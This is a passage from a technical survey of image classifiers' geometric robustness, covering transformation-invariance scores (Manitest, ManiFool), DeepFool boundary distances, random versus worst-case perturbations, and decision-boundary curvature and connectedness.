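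Fawzi and Frossard measure the length of a path along the transformation manifold. If $\gamma(t)$ is a path of transformations that starts from no change at $t = 0$ and ends at the final transformation at $t = 1$, its length is

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left\lVert \frac{d}{dt} I_{\gamma(t)} \right\rVert dt.$$

The expression under the integral is the speed at which the image moves through pixel space. For the thin white line 20 pixels tall, each one-pixel shift sideways adds about 6.3 to the length of the path. A ten-pixel shift therefore has a length of about 63, although the pixel distance between the first and last images is only about 6.3.

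For rotation, the speed per radian is the norm of the image's derivative with respect to the angle. Its square is the metric

$$G_\theta = \left\lVert \frac{\partial I_\theta}{\partial \theta} \right\rVert^2,$$

and the length of a turn is the integral of $\sqrt{G_\theta}$ over the angle. Fine detail makes the same turn longer. Suppose the brightness of a wheel-shaped pattern rises and falls $k$ times, as a sine wave, on the way round its centre. Its derivative then has $k$ times the norm of the image, so a turn of 30 degrees (0.52 radians) has a length of about 1.05 norms when $k = 2$ and 5.2 norms when $k = 10$. For a plain disc, $G_\theta = 0$.

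When the transformation has several parameters, $G$ becomes a matrix. Each entry is the inner product of two derivative images, the sum of the products of their corresponding pixels. A small change $v$ in the parameters has length $\sqrt{v^T G v}$. This length makes changes in pixels, radians and scale factors comparable, and it accounts for parameters that change the image in similar ways.

The distance $d(e, \tau)$ is the length of the shortest path from the identity $e$, which leaves the image alone, to the transformation $\tau$. The invariance score of a classifier $f$ on an image $I$ is then a constrained minimum over the transformation group $T$:

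$$\Delta_T(I; f) = \min_{\tau \in T} \frac{d(e,\tau)}{\lVert I \rVert} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(I_\tau) \neq f(I).$$

A classifier's overall score is the average over many images, and a higher score means more invariance. A score of 1 means that the image moves a distance equal to its norm before the label changes. For an upright bar three pixels wide, each pixel of sideways shift moves the image by $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.8, times its norm, so a score of 1.6 corresponds to a shift of about two pixels.

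The constraint requires the classifier's label for the transformed image to differ from its label for the original, so the calculation doesn't need the true class. A classifier that is exactly invariant to the whole group has no finite score, because no transformation in the group changes its label. Averaging can also hide low scores on individual images. A classifier that scores 0.1 and 3.9 on two images averages 2.0, which is higher than the average of one that scores 1.5 on both, even though a very small transformation changes the first classifier's label on one image.

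### The Fast Marching search

Fawzi and Frossard's method, Manitest, lays a grid over the transformations, with steps of half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotation and 0.1 for scale. It then searches the grid outwards with the Fast Marching algorithm.

1. Give the identity distance 0 and every other grid point infinite distance.
2. Take the grid point with the smallest distance not yet fixed, fix its distance, and classify the image under that transformation.
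3. If the label differs from the original one, stop. The distance divided by the image's norm is the score.
4. Otherwise use the metric to estimate the distances of the neighbouring points through this one, keep any estimate that is lower than the old value, and go back to step 2.

Because the search fixes points in order of increasing distance, the first label change it finds is the nearest one on the grid, up to errors in the estimated distances. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, is almost the same but only allows paths along grid lines. On a square grid, it would give a distance of 7 to a point three steps across and four up, when the true distance is 5. Fast Marching lets a path cross between two neighbouring points by interpolating their distances.

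The computation required grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters. With 20 steps per parameter, a full grid has 400 points for two parameters, 160,000 for four and 64 million for the six of an affine map. Manitest builds the grid as it goes and stops at the first label change, so it rarely computes every point, but the number it does compute still grows exponentially.

The search is also approximate. Its distances provably converge to the true ones as the grid becomes finer if a step adds the same distance in every direction. This condition does not hold for real images, but Fawzi and Frossard found the estimates accurate for small enough steps. The search can also miss a small label-changing region that lies entirely between grid points.

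### Scores on digits and small photographs

Fawzi and Frossard compared four classifiers on MNIST. The first, a linear support vector machine (SVM), separates classes with flat boundaries. The second, an RBF-SVM, has curved boundaries because its output depends on an image's pixel distances to stored training examples. The third was a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and pooling, and the fourth used Bruna and Mallat's scattering features.

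| | Linear SVM | RBF-SVM | Convolutional network | Scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (%) | 8.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Score, shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Score, rotation and scaling | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Score, all similarities | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The two classifiers with pooling or averaging built in are clearly more invariant than the SVMs. These two have almost equal test errors, but a shift has to be about a quarter longer to change the scattering classifier's label. This fits the bound on how much a shift can change scattering features. The difference of 0.1 in the other two rows is too small to draw much of a conclusion from.

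In every column, the score for all similarities is the lowest. The similarity group contains every shift and every combination of rotation and scaling, so it includes any label-changing transformation found in a smaller group and may offer a shorter path to it. Enlarging the group therefore cannot raise the true minimum. If a search method's score rises when the group grows, the method has missed a transformation it could have found.

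Adding transformed digits to the training set raised the RBF-SVM's similarity score by about 50%. The added digits were shifted by up to 3 pixels, rotated by up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and scaled by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. The RBF-SVM then scored higher than the convolutional network and roughly matched scattering. The convolutional network was not trained on transformed digits, so this was not a fair comparison of the designs. But it does show that, on digits, a classifier with no built-in invariance to shifts or rotations can learn roughly as much invariance as careful design provides.

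Fawzi and Frossard measured the invariance of convolutional networks with one, two and three layers on CIFAR-10, where their test errors were 35.6%, 25.0% and 22.7%. The invariance score rose with each added layer for all three groups of transformations. It rose strongly from two layers to three, even though the error fell by only 2.3 points. However, each added layer included its own pooling step, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of more pooling.

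Scores were also much lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. When an image's score under the three-layer network was average or lower, a person could hardly tell the original from the transformed copy that changed the network's label. The network had classified all these originals correctly.

### ManiFool

*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaced the outward search with a descent towards the decision boundary. Its algorithm, ManiFool, follows the gradient, as DeepFool does, but stays on the transformation manifold. Let $F$ again be the current class's score minus that of another class.

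1. Compute the gradient $\nabla F$ at the current image. The lead falls fastest in the opposite direction, but moving the pixels that way would usually produce something other than a transformed copy of the original.
2. Keep the part of this direction that a transformation can produce. Let the columns of a matrix $J$ record how every pixel changes as each parameter increases. These columns span the tangent space, the flat surface that touches the manifold at the current image. Projecting onto it gives the parameter change
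$$u = -(J^T J)^{-1} J^T \nabla F .$$
3. Turn $u$ into a transformation. A straight step in the tangent space would leave the curved manifold, so the algorithm forms the matrix exponential $\exp\big(\sum_j u_j A_j\big)$, where $A_j$ is the matrix for an infinitesimal change in parameter $j$, and applies the result to the image. For rotation alone, this is the ordinary rotation by the angle $u$.
4. Classify the new image. If the label is the same, start again from there.
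5. Repeat the whole descent for several of the highest-scoring rival classes and keep the transformation with the shortest path.

The matrix $J^T J$ in step 2 is Manitest's metric $G$. The projection can increase the distance to the boundary, as it does for the two-pixel classifier $F(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$. From the point $(3, 4)$, where $F = 20$, the boundary is 4 units away along the gradient. If the available transformations can only change the first pixel, the projected gradient is $(3, 0)$, and the boundary is $20/3$, or about 6.7, units away along it.

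Kanbak and colleagues chose the length of each step to reduce the original label's lead as much as possible. They also added part of the previous step as momentum, which makes the descent less likely to stall. To measure the size of the resulting transformation, they combined all the steps into one, applied it gradually along a direct path, and added up the pixel distances between successive images. This path may not be the shortest, so the estimate can be too high.

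They ran both methods on 1,000 MNIST digits with a small convolutional network and measured distances the same way for both. Times are averages per image.

| Transformations | Parameters | ManiFool score | ManiFool time (s) | Manitest score | Manitest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | 1.68 | 2.6 | 1.54 | 2.7 |
| Shifts and rotation | 3 | 1.40 | 3.6 | 1.33 | 23.9 |
| Shifts and scaling | 3 | 1.41 | 6.2 | 1.32 | 34.6 |
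| Shifts, rotation and scaling | 4 | 1.26 | 3.1 | 1.25 | 29.5 |

Both methods search for the smallest transformation that changes the label, and every transformation they report does change it, so the lower score is more accurate. Manitest was always at least slightly more accurate. With four parameters the difference was under 1%, and ManiFool was more than nine times as fast. However, ManiFool's gradient search can miss the worst transformation. Later work on rotations and shifts raised this objection.

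Scores from different papers can't be compared reliably. The 2015 convolutional network had a Manitest similarity score of 1.5, while this network, which had the same basic layout, scored 1.25.

### Large networks and retraining

ManiFool was fast enough for Kanbak and colleagues to measure the invariance of networks trained on ImageNet, using 5,000 validation images. They compared AlexNet with two later families of convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet. Small transformations, some imperceptible, changed the labels that each network assigned.

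Within each family, deeper networks were more invariant, so the CIFAR-10 trend held at a much larger scale. Across families, neither depth nor the number of parameters determined invariance. ResNet-18 was less invariant than VGG-16 despite being deeper, and VGG-16 was less invariant than ResNet-50 despite having more parameters.

Kanbak and colleagues also tested random transformations of a given path length, increasing the length until at least half of them changed the label. The resulting scores were correlated with the worst-case scores but ranked the networks slightly differently, with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 ahead of the VGG networks. The rankings can differ because the worst-case score depends only on the nearest label change along the manifold. If a narrow strip of another class lies close to the image, that score is low, even though most random transformations miss the strip.

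In a last experiment, they retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images that ManiFool had transformed just enough to change their labels. One extra pass through the data raised the affine invariance score from 1.13 to 1.78. Random transformations of typical ManiFool length raised it to 1.55, about two thirds of that gain, and an extra pass over ordinary images gave 1.10.

ManiFool produced both the training images and the score, so part of the remaining gain might mean only that the network had become harder for ManiFool to search. The random test does not have this problem, and its rate of label changes at a path length of 2.5 fell by more than 20%. The retraining lowered test accuracy by 0.6%.

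### Internal measures since 2023

A score based on labels doesn't show where in the network the invariance arises. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, returned to individual units with a measure that needs no firing threshold. They record a unit's value for many images under many transformations and compute

$$\text{normalized variance} = \frac{\text{variance across transformations, averaged over images}}{\text{variance across images, averaged over transformations}} .$$

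Suppose a unit outputs 4, 5 and 6 for one image at three angles, and 10, 11 and 12 for another. The variance across angles is 1 for each image, and the variance between the two images is 18 at each angle. Dividing the first by the second gives a normalized variance of 1/18, or about 0.06. Lower values mean greater invariance, and 0 means exact invariance. At 1, transforming the image changes the unit's output as much as replacing it with a different image.

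Quiroga and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with increasingly wide ranges of rotations, scalings or shifts, and checked whether the measures reflected the growing invariance. Normalized variance reflected it, mostly in the last layers before the output, but Goodfellow and colleagues' score did not and often indicated less invariance after augmentation. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older score, because Quiroga and colleagues saved memory by estimating the 1% threshold from a normal distribution instead of counting actual responses.

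A high normalized variance can mean either that a unit no longer encodes the image's content or that the network has moved the information to other units. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) separates these cases with two scores per layer, each from 0 to 1. The method looks for spatial patterns in the original features that correlate with patterns in the transformed features. The equivariance score is the average correlation, and it stays high if the information remains linearly recoverable in any arrangement. The invariance score is high only if the matching patterns are also the same in both.

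In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. The test used mild affine transformations, with rotations of at most 15 degrees. Lenc and Vedaldi's corrections had suggested the same pattern in an older network. Augmentation raised both scores in the deepest layer, invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41 and equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62. The extra invariance therefore did not come from discarding information about pose.

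Internal measures and label-based scores can rank networks in opposite orders. In a network built with group convolutions, a quarter turn moves the response from one map to the next, so the normalized variance of a single map can be high even though the final label never changes. In another network, the last features may hardly move under a rotation, but the label can still change if the image lies close to the decision boundary.

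Internal measures also disagree with one another, because each makes its own assumption about how features should transform. Schlesinger and colleagues avoid specifying this by checking whether the similarities between images in a layer's features stay the same when all the images are transformed. On networks that process sets of points instead of images, this test correctly ranked a provably rotation-equivariant network first and an untrained one last. A measure based on the Lie derivative, the rate of change under a tiny transformation, reversed those two places because the untrained network's output was nearly constant and so changed little.

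Schlesinger and colleagues also found that Lin and colleagues' equivariance score drops for steerable networks, in which a rotation mixes the channels as well as moving the positions. Schlesinger and colleagues' own test can indicate a failure when a network has only rearranged its information in an unusual way, and it barely detects the loss of detail when a network samples its feature maps too coarsely.

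## Distance to the boundary in worst-case and random directions since 2016

The invariance score counts only the changes that a shift, rotation or other transformation can produce. If every pixel may change freely, a much smaller change is usually enough to alter the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the labels assigned by GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, with perturbations whose length averaged about 0.2% of the image's norm. Yet such networks tolerate random noise hundreds of times stronger than these perturbations. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) explained that this happens because nearly every random direction in a space with many dimensions runs almost parallel to the nearest boundary.

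### Estimating the distance

At each step, DeepFool uses the linear distance formula to estimate how far away each rival class is, then moves to the closest estimated boundary. Suppose a rival class fills a disc of radius 1, so that $F(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$, and the search starts at $(2, 0)$, 1 unit from the disc. There $F = 3$ and the gradient has length 4, so the first step has length 0.75. The next two have lengths 0.225 and about 0.025. The search is now within 0.001 of the boundary, and on this curve further steps would bring it closer without crossing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore lengthen the total perturbation by 2%, which here gives a label-changing perturbation of length 1.02. On real networks, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps.

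DeepFool can also miss the nearest boundary. Suppose the current class's lead falls gently to the right and reaches zero after 3 units, while to the left it rises slightly and then falls steeply to zero after 1 unit. DeepFool follows the gradient at the starting point, so it moves right and reports a distance of about 3, although the nearest boundary is 1 unit away.

A search that finds a label change at distance 3 gives an upper bound of 3 on the distance to the boundary, while a failed search gives no bound. A lower bound requires a verifier, a program that proves that no perturbation shorter than some length changes the label. One simple proof limits how fast the scores can change. If the top score leads the next highest by 20, and this lead provably never changes by more than 10 per unit of distance, the boundary is at least 2 units away. If DeepFool also finds a label change at 4 units,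 the true distance is between 2 and 4. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) name verification as a way to check DeepFool's estimates, but most published distances are only upper bounds.

These bounds can be loose. The fast gradient sign method, an older and quicker search, takes a single step that changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with DeepFool on six networks trained in the ordinary way. The distances below are averages, given as a percentage of the image's norm.

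| Network | Dataset | Test error (%) | DeepFool (% of norm) | Gradient sign (% of norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.7 | 11 | 39 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5 | 2.3 | 12 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6 | 3.0 | 13 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6 | 0.27 | 3.5 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3 | 0.19 | 4.7 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gradient sign method, which was run with one step size for all images, the smallest that changed 90% of the labels. Still, the method overestimated the distance to GoogLeNet's boundary by a factor of about 25. It also placed GoogLeNet's boundary farther from the images than CaffeNet's, whereas DeepFool found GoogLeNet's to be closer.

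A loose bound can also distort the measured effect of training. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on gradient-sign images, measuring distance with the gradient-sign method exaggerated the gain. It also missed a decrease in distance after the first extra pass through the data, which DeepFool detected.

Better searches have since tightened the bounds. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run several searches on each image and keep the shortest perturbation found. On one ImageNet model, with perturbations of Euclidean length at most 3, AutoAttack (the standard set of four searches) left 20.3% of the images correctly classified, and the new combination left 15.5%. Both figures are upper bounds that further searching could lower.

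### Random directions and random subspaces

For a flat boundary, a short calculation shows how much longer a random step must be. Let $r$ be the boundary distance and $n$ the direction of the shortest path, with length 1. Moving a distance $t$ along another direction $v$, also of length 1, brings the image closer to the boundary by $t\,\langle v, n\rangle$, where the brackets denote the inner product. The image reaches the boundary when this equals $r$, so

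$$|t| = \frac{r}{|\langle v, n\rangle|}.$$

The absolute values allow a step either way along the line, since one of the two ways leads away from the boundary.

To find the typical size of $\langle v, n\rangle$, choose coordinates so that $n$ is the first axis. The inner product is then the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $v$ add up to 1, and no coordinate is special if $v$ is random, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical inner product is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$, and

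$$|t| \approx \sqrt d\; r.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3{,}072$, so the boundary is about 55 times farther away in a random direction than in the worst-case direction. For an ImageNet photograph with $d = 150{,}528$, the factor is about 388. GoogLeNet's average worst-case distance is 0.19% of the image's norm, so its distance in a random direction would be roughly 74% of the norm.

The distance to the boundary in a random direction varies widely around $\sqrt d$ times the shortest distance. In high dimensions, the component of a random direction perpendicular to a flat boundary is close to normally distributed, so the distance is more than about $1.5\sqrt d$ times the shortest distance in half of all directions, and more than about $8\sqrt d$ times in one in ten.

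Fawzi and colleagues also studied what they call semi-random noise, which lies between the random and worst cases. They pick a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, meaning all combinations of $m$ random directions, and look for the shortest perturbation within it that changes the label. With $m = 1$ this is random noise, and with $m = d$ its length is the ordinary distance to the boundary.

In a flat-boundary problem, the best direction in the subspace is the projection of $n$ onto it. This projection retains $m$ of the $d$ coordinates, whose squares average $1/d$ each, so its squared length is about $m/d$ and its length about $\sqrt{m/d}$. The required distance is

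$$r_S \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r.$$

If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the factor is only 10, whatever the image size. For a photograph, a random subspace of 10 dimensions reduces the factor from 388 to about 123. So an attacker who controls only a small, randomly chosen share of the directions can still find a small perturbation. The estimate also becomes more reliable as $m$ grows, because variations across many coordinates average out.

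### When the boundary curves

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues defined a measure of curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays inside one class's region, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The curvature $\kappa$ of the whole boundary is the inverse of the smallest radius at any point. A flat boundary has $\kappa = 0$, and a sphere of radius $R$ has $\kappa = 1/R$.

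This measure depends on more than local bending. If one class occupies a thin slab of width $w$ between two parallel flat walls, no ball wider than $w$ fits inside, so $\kappa$ is $2/w$. The principal curvatures, which later studies used, are zero on both walls.

Leaving out a factor that approaches 1 as $m$ grows, the flat-boundary result survives if

$$\kappa\, r \le 0.2\,\frac{m}{d}.$$

With high probability, the ratio $r_S/r$ then lies between about $0.875\sqrt{d/m}$ and $1.45\sqrt{d/m}$. The condition requires a ball with a radius of at least $5\,(d/m)$ times the boundary distance, which is 500 times for $m = 0.01d$ and over 15,000 times for a single random direction on CIFAR-10. In the single-direction case, the omitted factor makes the condition much stricter still.

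The factor $d/m$ arises because a perturbation in a random subspace moves about $\sqrt{d/m}\;r$ sideways while moving only $r$ toward the boundary. A surface of radius $R$ departs from its tangent plane by roughly the square of the sideways distance divided by $2R$, which here is $(d/m)\,r^2/2R$. If $R = 5\,(d/m)\,r$, the departure is a tenth of $r$, too small to change the result much.

If the boundary bends more sharply than the condition allows, the estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose the other class occupies a ball whose radius is 10 times the image's distance $r$ from the boundary. A straight line from the image hits the ball only if it lies within about 65 degrees of the shortest path. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is typically about 89 degrees from that path, so it misses the ball. If the image is instead inside a ball of the same size occupied by its own class, still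 at distance $r$ from the edge, a step at right angles to the shortest path reaches the edge after about $4.4r$ rather than the estimated $55r$. Random noise would then be nearly as dangerous as chosen perturbations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Fawzi and colleagues note that a weaker one would be enough if the boundary's shape were known.

With more than two classes, the condition applies separately to the boundary with each competing class, and only if that boundary is close enough to matter. This matters because these boundaries can meet at a sharp corner, where the combined surface has infinite curvature even if the classifier is linear.

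### Measured ratios

Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 images per network. For each image, they drew a new random subspace and searched it with a method similar to DeepFool. The table gives the average $r_S/r$, converted from their published ratios of measured to predicted values.

| | d/m = 4 | d/m = 16 | d/m = 36 | d/m = 64 | d/m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for a flat boundary | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
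| LeNet, MNIST | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 10.4 |

The averages were within 10% of the prediction everywhere. Individual images varied more, especially on MNIST, where the standard deviation at $d/m = 100$ was 34% of the predicted value, compared with 6% to 8% on ImageNet. Much of this difference is expected, because a hundredth of the dimensions is about 8 on MNIST and about 1,500 on ImageNet.

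The close agreement is good but indirect evidence that these boundaries are nearly flat over the distances tested. Both distances in each ratio are upper bounds found by a search. The smallest subspaces measured have a hundredth of the input's dimensions, so the measurements do not test the $\sqrt d$ result for single random directions. For that case, Fawzi and colleagues show an image of a cauliflower that VGG-F labels an artichoke when perturbed. The random noise needed to change the label is plainly visible, the perturbation from a 10-dimensional subspace is much fainter, and the worst-case perturbation is fainter still.

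Fawzi and colleagues also drew two-dimensional cuts through the boundaries of three classifiers, which looked almost straight except where boundaries with different classes met. In one of them, the bending was small enough to satisfy the condition for $m = 0.001d$. But a cut through one random direction can easily miss the most sharply bent part of the boundary, which determines $\kappa$. They did not estimate $\kappa$ itself, because it is hard to compute in so many dimensions.

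In another experiment, the subspace consisted of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at many sizes and positions, with $d/m = 228$. The formula predicts a factor of about 15. The resulting perturbation was invisible and changed the label to "pineapple", even though a subspace made of words is not random.

### Distance during training

Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to measure the distance from 1,000 training and 1,000 test images to the decision boundary after every pass through the training data. Their main example was a convolutional network trained for 40 passes on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

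Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped after the first pass through the training data, then fell steadily. It was about the same for training and test images. In a fully connected network on MNIST, the distance also fell, but by less, and only after the error had almost reached zero. Since the distance is roughly the predicted class's lead in score divided by the length of that lead's gradient, the gradient must have grown faster than the lead.

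Mickisch and colleagues found evidence against two explanations for the shrinking distance. One was overfitting, which should raise the test error, but the test error was still improving as the distance fell. The other was that the networks were too small to be accurate while keeping their boundaries far from the data, but the same architectures kept them further away under adversarial training, in which adversarial images replaced half of each batch. With this training, the average distance fell only slightly on Fashion-MNIST, while on MNIST it tended to rise and was nearly twice that of ordinary training.

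Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distance to it shrank during both kinds of training. This is plausible because the loss penalizes mistakes, which pulls the boundary towards the misclassified images. An unusually small distance might help to detect errors.

These results come from small networks on easy datasets. The abstract includes CIFAR-10, but according to the appendix, those results will follow in a later version. DeepFool's accuracy may also have changed during training, which would distort the trend.

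### Comparing distances across models

Scionis and colleagues tested 30 models trained to resist adversarial perturbations, using 1,000 images per test and pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models each classified 58% to 77% of the images correctly under perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, so the nearest error found for a typical image was more than 0.5 away. The other three classified less than 8% correctly, and two of these had been trained only against changes to a few pixels. On ImageNet, none of the ten models classified more than 32% correctly under perturbations of length up to 3, so the nearest error found for a typical image was less than 3 away.

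The benchmark has no ordinarily trained networks. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found larger distances after adversarial training. The DeepFool percentages from 2015 are not directly comparable with the newer distances because they are shares of the image's norm, which depends on how the image is preprocessed. For example, if an image's pixels alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, subtracting the average brightness, a common first step, leaves values of −0.1 and 0.1 and reduces the norm to about a fifth. The same distance to the boundary is then about five times larger as a share of the norm.

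Absolute distances depend on the pixel scale and the image size. A distance of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 127.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Larger images can have larger distances because distance combines the changes across all pixels. Suppose a program enlarges every image by replacing each pixel with a block of four copies, and the classifier first averages each block. The classifier makes the same decisions, but its distances to the boundary double.

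Dividing the distance by $\sqrt d$ corrects for this. A distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to changing every value by about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255, and a distance of 3 on ImageNet to about 2.0 levels. The ImageNet models did much worse at a similar level of change, but they also had to distinguish 1,000 classes and were trained against different perturbations, so image size alone does not explain the gap.

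The choice of norm can change both the distances and the ranking of models. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the distance to a flat boundary is the lead divided by the gradient's length in the "dual" norm. The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ norms are dual to each other. For the two-pixel classifier with a lead of 20 and gradient $(3, 4)$, the Euclidean distance is 4, the $\ell_\infty$ distance is $20/7$, or about 2.9, and the $\ell_1$ distance is $20/4 = 5$.

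In high dimensions the gap can be much larger. The $\ell_\infty$ distance can be anywhere from the Euclidean distance down to that distance divided by $\sqrt d$, depending on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses $\ell_\infty$ distances in place of Euclidean ones. It argues that boundaries near images are flat in almost all directions, so the nearest points under both norms should lie on the same nearly flat piece. Even if they do, the ratio between the two distances can differ between models. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models over all perturbation sizes, and the best model under $\ell_\infty$ came 16th under the Euclidean norm.

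Rankings also depend on the distance at which the models are compared. When Scionis and colleagues varied this distance, using the Euclidean norm on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. At a distance of 0.5, one model still classified 70% of the images correctly and another 59%, but the second did better at larger distances.

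## The shape of the decision boundary: measurements since 2017

The ratios between random and worst-case distances are consistent with a nearly flat boundary, but they are indirect evidence about its shape. In 2017 researchers began to measure the shape directly. They found that near a typical image, the boundary is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and that many of the curved directions are the same for different images. Measurements from 2026 support most of these findings, but they were made almost entirely on small photographs.

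### Principal curvatures

Let $F$ be the score of the image's own class minus that of a rival, so that $F$ is positive on the image's side of the boundary. At a boundary point, the gradient $\nabla F$ is perpendicular to the surface and points to the image's side. The other $d-1$ perpendicular directions run along the surface and are called tangent directions. The curvature along a tangent direction $v$ of length 1 is

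$$\kappa(v) = -\frac{v^T H v}{\lVert \nabla F \rVert},$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$, which records how fast the gradient changes. The minus sign is a convention. It makes $\kappa$ positive where the boundary bends round the image and negative where it bends away, so that the rival's region bulges towards the image.

The formula follows from how far the surface departs from its tangent plane. A step of length $s$ along $v$ changes $F$ by about $\tfrac12 s^2\, v^T H v$, because the gradient has no component along $v$. Returning to $F = 0$ takes a move of $\tfrac12 \kappa s^2$ towards the image's side.

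Suppose the image's class fills a disc of radius $R$, so $F = R^2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$. At the point $(R, 0)$, the gradient has length $2R$ and the second derivative along the tangent direction $(0, 1)$ is $-2$. The curvature is therefore $2/(2R) = 1/R$, so a smaller circle bends more. If the rival class fills the disc instead, $F$ changes sign and the curvature is $-1/R$.

In more than two dimensions, the curvature at a point depends on the direction. The largest curvature in any tangent direction is the first principal curvature, the largest among directions perpendicular to that one is the second, and so on. A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. A cylinder of radius 2 has principal curvatures of 0.5 (or −0.5, seen from outside) and 0. A saddle has one positive and one negative principal curvature, so their average can be zero even where the surface is strongly curved.

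The curvature formula is hard to apply to most image classifiers because they use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The formula gives zero inside each piece and is undefined at the creases. Similarly, a regular polygon with 100 sides is almost a circle, but the formula gives zero along each side and is undefined at the corners, where the outline turns by 3.6 degrees.

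One remedy is to compare the gradients of $F$ at two points a short distance apart. This detects the turn at a crease, but the result depends on the distance chosen. The other is to replace ReLU with a smooth function. Paiton and colleagues trained their networks with ELU, whose slope changes continuously, and report little effect on accuracy. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, by Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, cites a classical theorem that smooth surfaces can approximate any piecewise linear surface as closely as desired. But rounding a crease over a shorter distance makes the curvature there larger, so curvature is only meaningful for a ReLU network at a stated scale.

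### Are classification regions in one piece?

A class might occupy one large region of pixel space or thousands of small, separate ones. A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path that never leaves it. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for such paths between pairs of points with the same label.

1. Take the midpoint of the two images. If it has a different label, add the smallest perturbation found that restores the label.
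2. Join the midpoint to both images with straight lines and classify points sampled along them.
3. If any sampled point has the wrong label, repeat the procedure separately on each half.

They ran the search on CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. In the first, both were validation images with the same predicted label. In the second, one was a picture of something else, perturbed until it got that label, and in the third, one was random noise perturbed in the same way. The search always found a path, and the paths were nearly straight, so a photograph of a puma and a patch of noise that CaffeNet classifies as a puma seem to lie in the same region.

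This is good evidence for connectedness but not a proof. Sampling points along a line can miss a thin strip of another class, and small islands could exist where none of the test points fell. If 0.3% of pairs lay in separate pieces, 1,000 random pairs would still all be connected about 5% of the time. A failed search would not have proved disconnectedness either, because a path might exist that the procedure cannot find. Two-dimensional pictures of the boundary cannot settle the question, because two islands in a slice can join outside it.

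A region is convex if every weighted average of its points stays inside it, and a connected region need not be convex. For networks trained on ImageNet, Fawzi and colleagues found that a random mixture of two images from the same region kept the label about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually did not. So a typical region is connected, as far as anyone can tell, but it is not convex, although a straight line between two of its images mostly stays inside it.

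The same team presented these findings at a conference as *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks* (2018).

### A few curved directions

Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundaries of two convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network, using 1,000 validation images from CIFAR-10. They computed the principal curvatures at the boundary point nearest to each image and averaged the sorted lists. Most values were close to zero, but a few were strongly positive or strongly negative.

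The listed curvatures were skewed toward one sign, but the paper's text and its table differ on which. The table and the detection algorithm built on it both indicate that, on average, the boundary bends away from natural images, which is negative curvature in the convention used here.

This bias can be used to distinguish adversarially perturbed images from originals. When a perturbation carries an image just across the boundary, the average curvature changes sign because the image is now on the other side of the same surface. For LeNet, the sign was as expected for 97% of the original images and 96% of the perturbed ones, and for Network in Network the figures were 94% and 93%. Averaging $v^T H v$ over random tangent directions gives the average curvature without computing thousands of principal curvatures.

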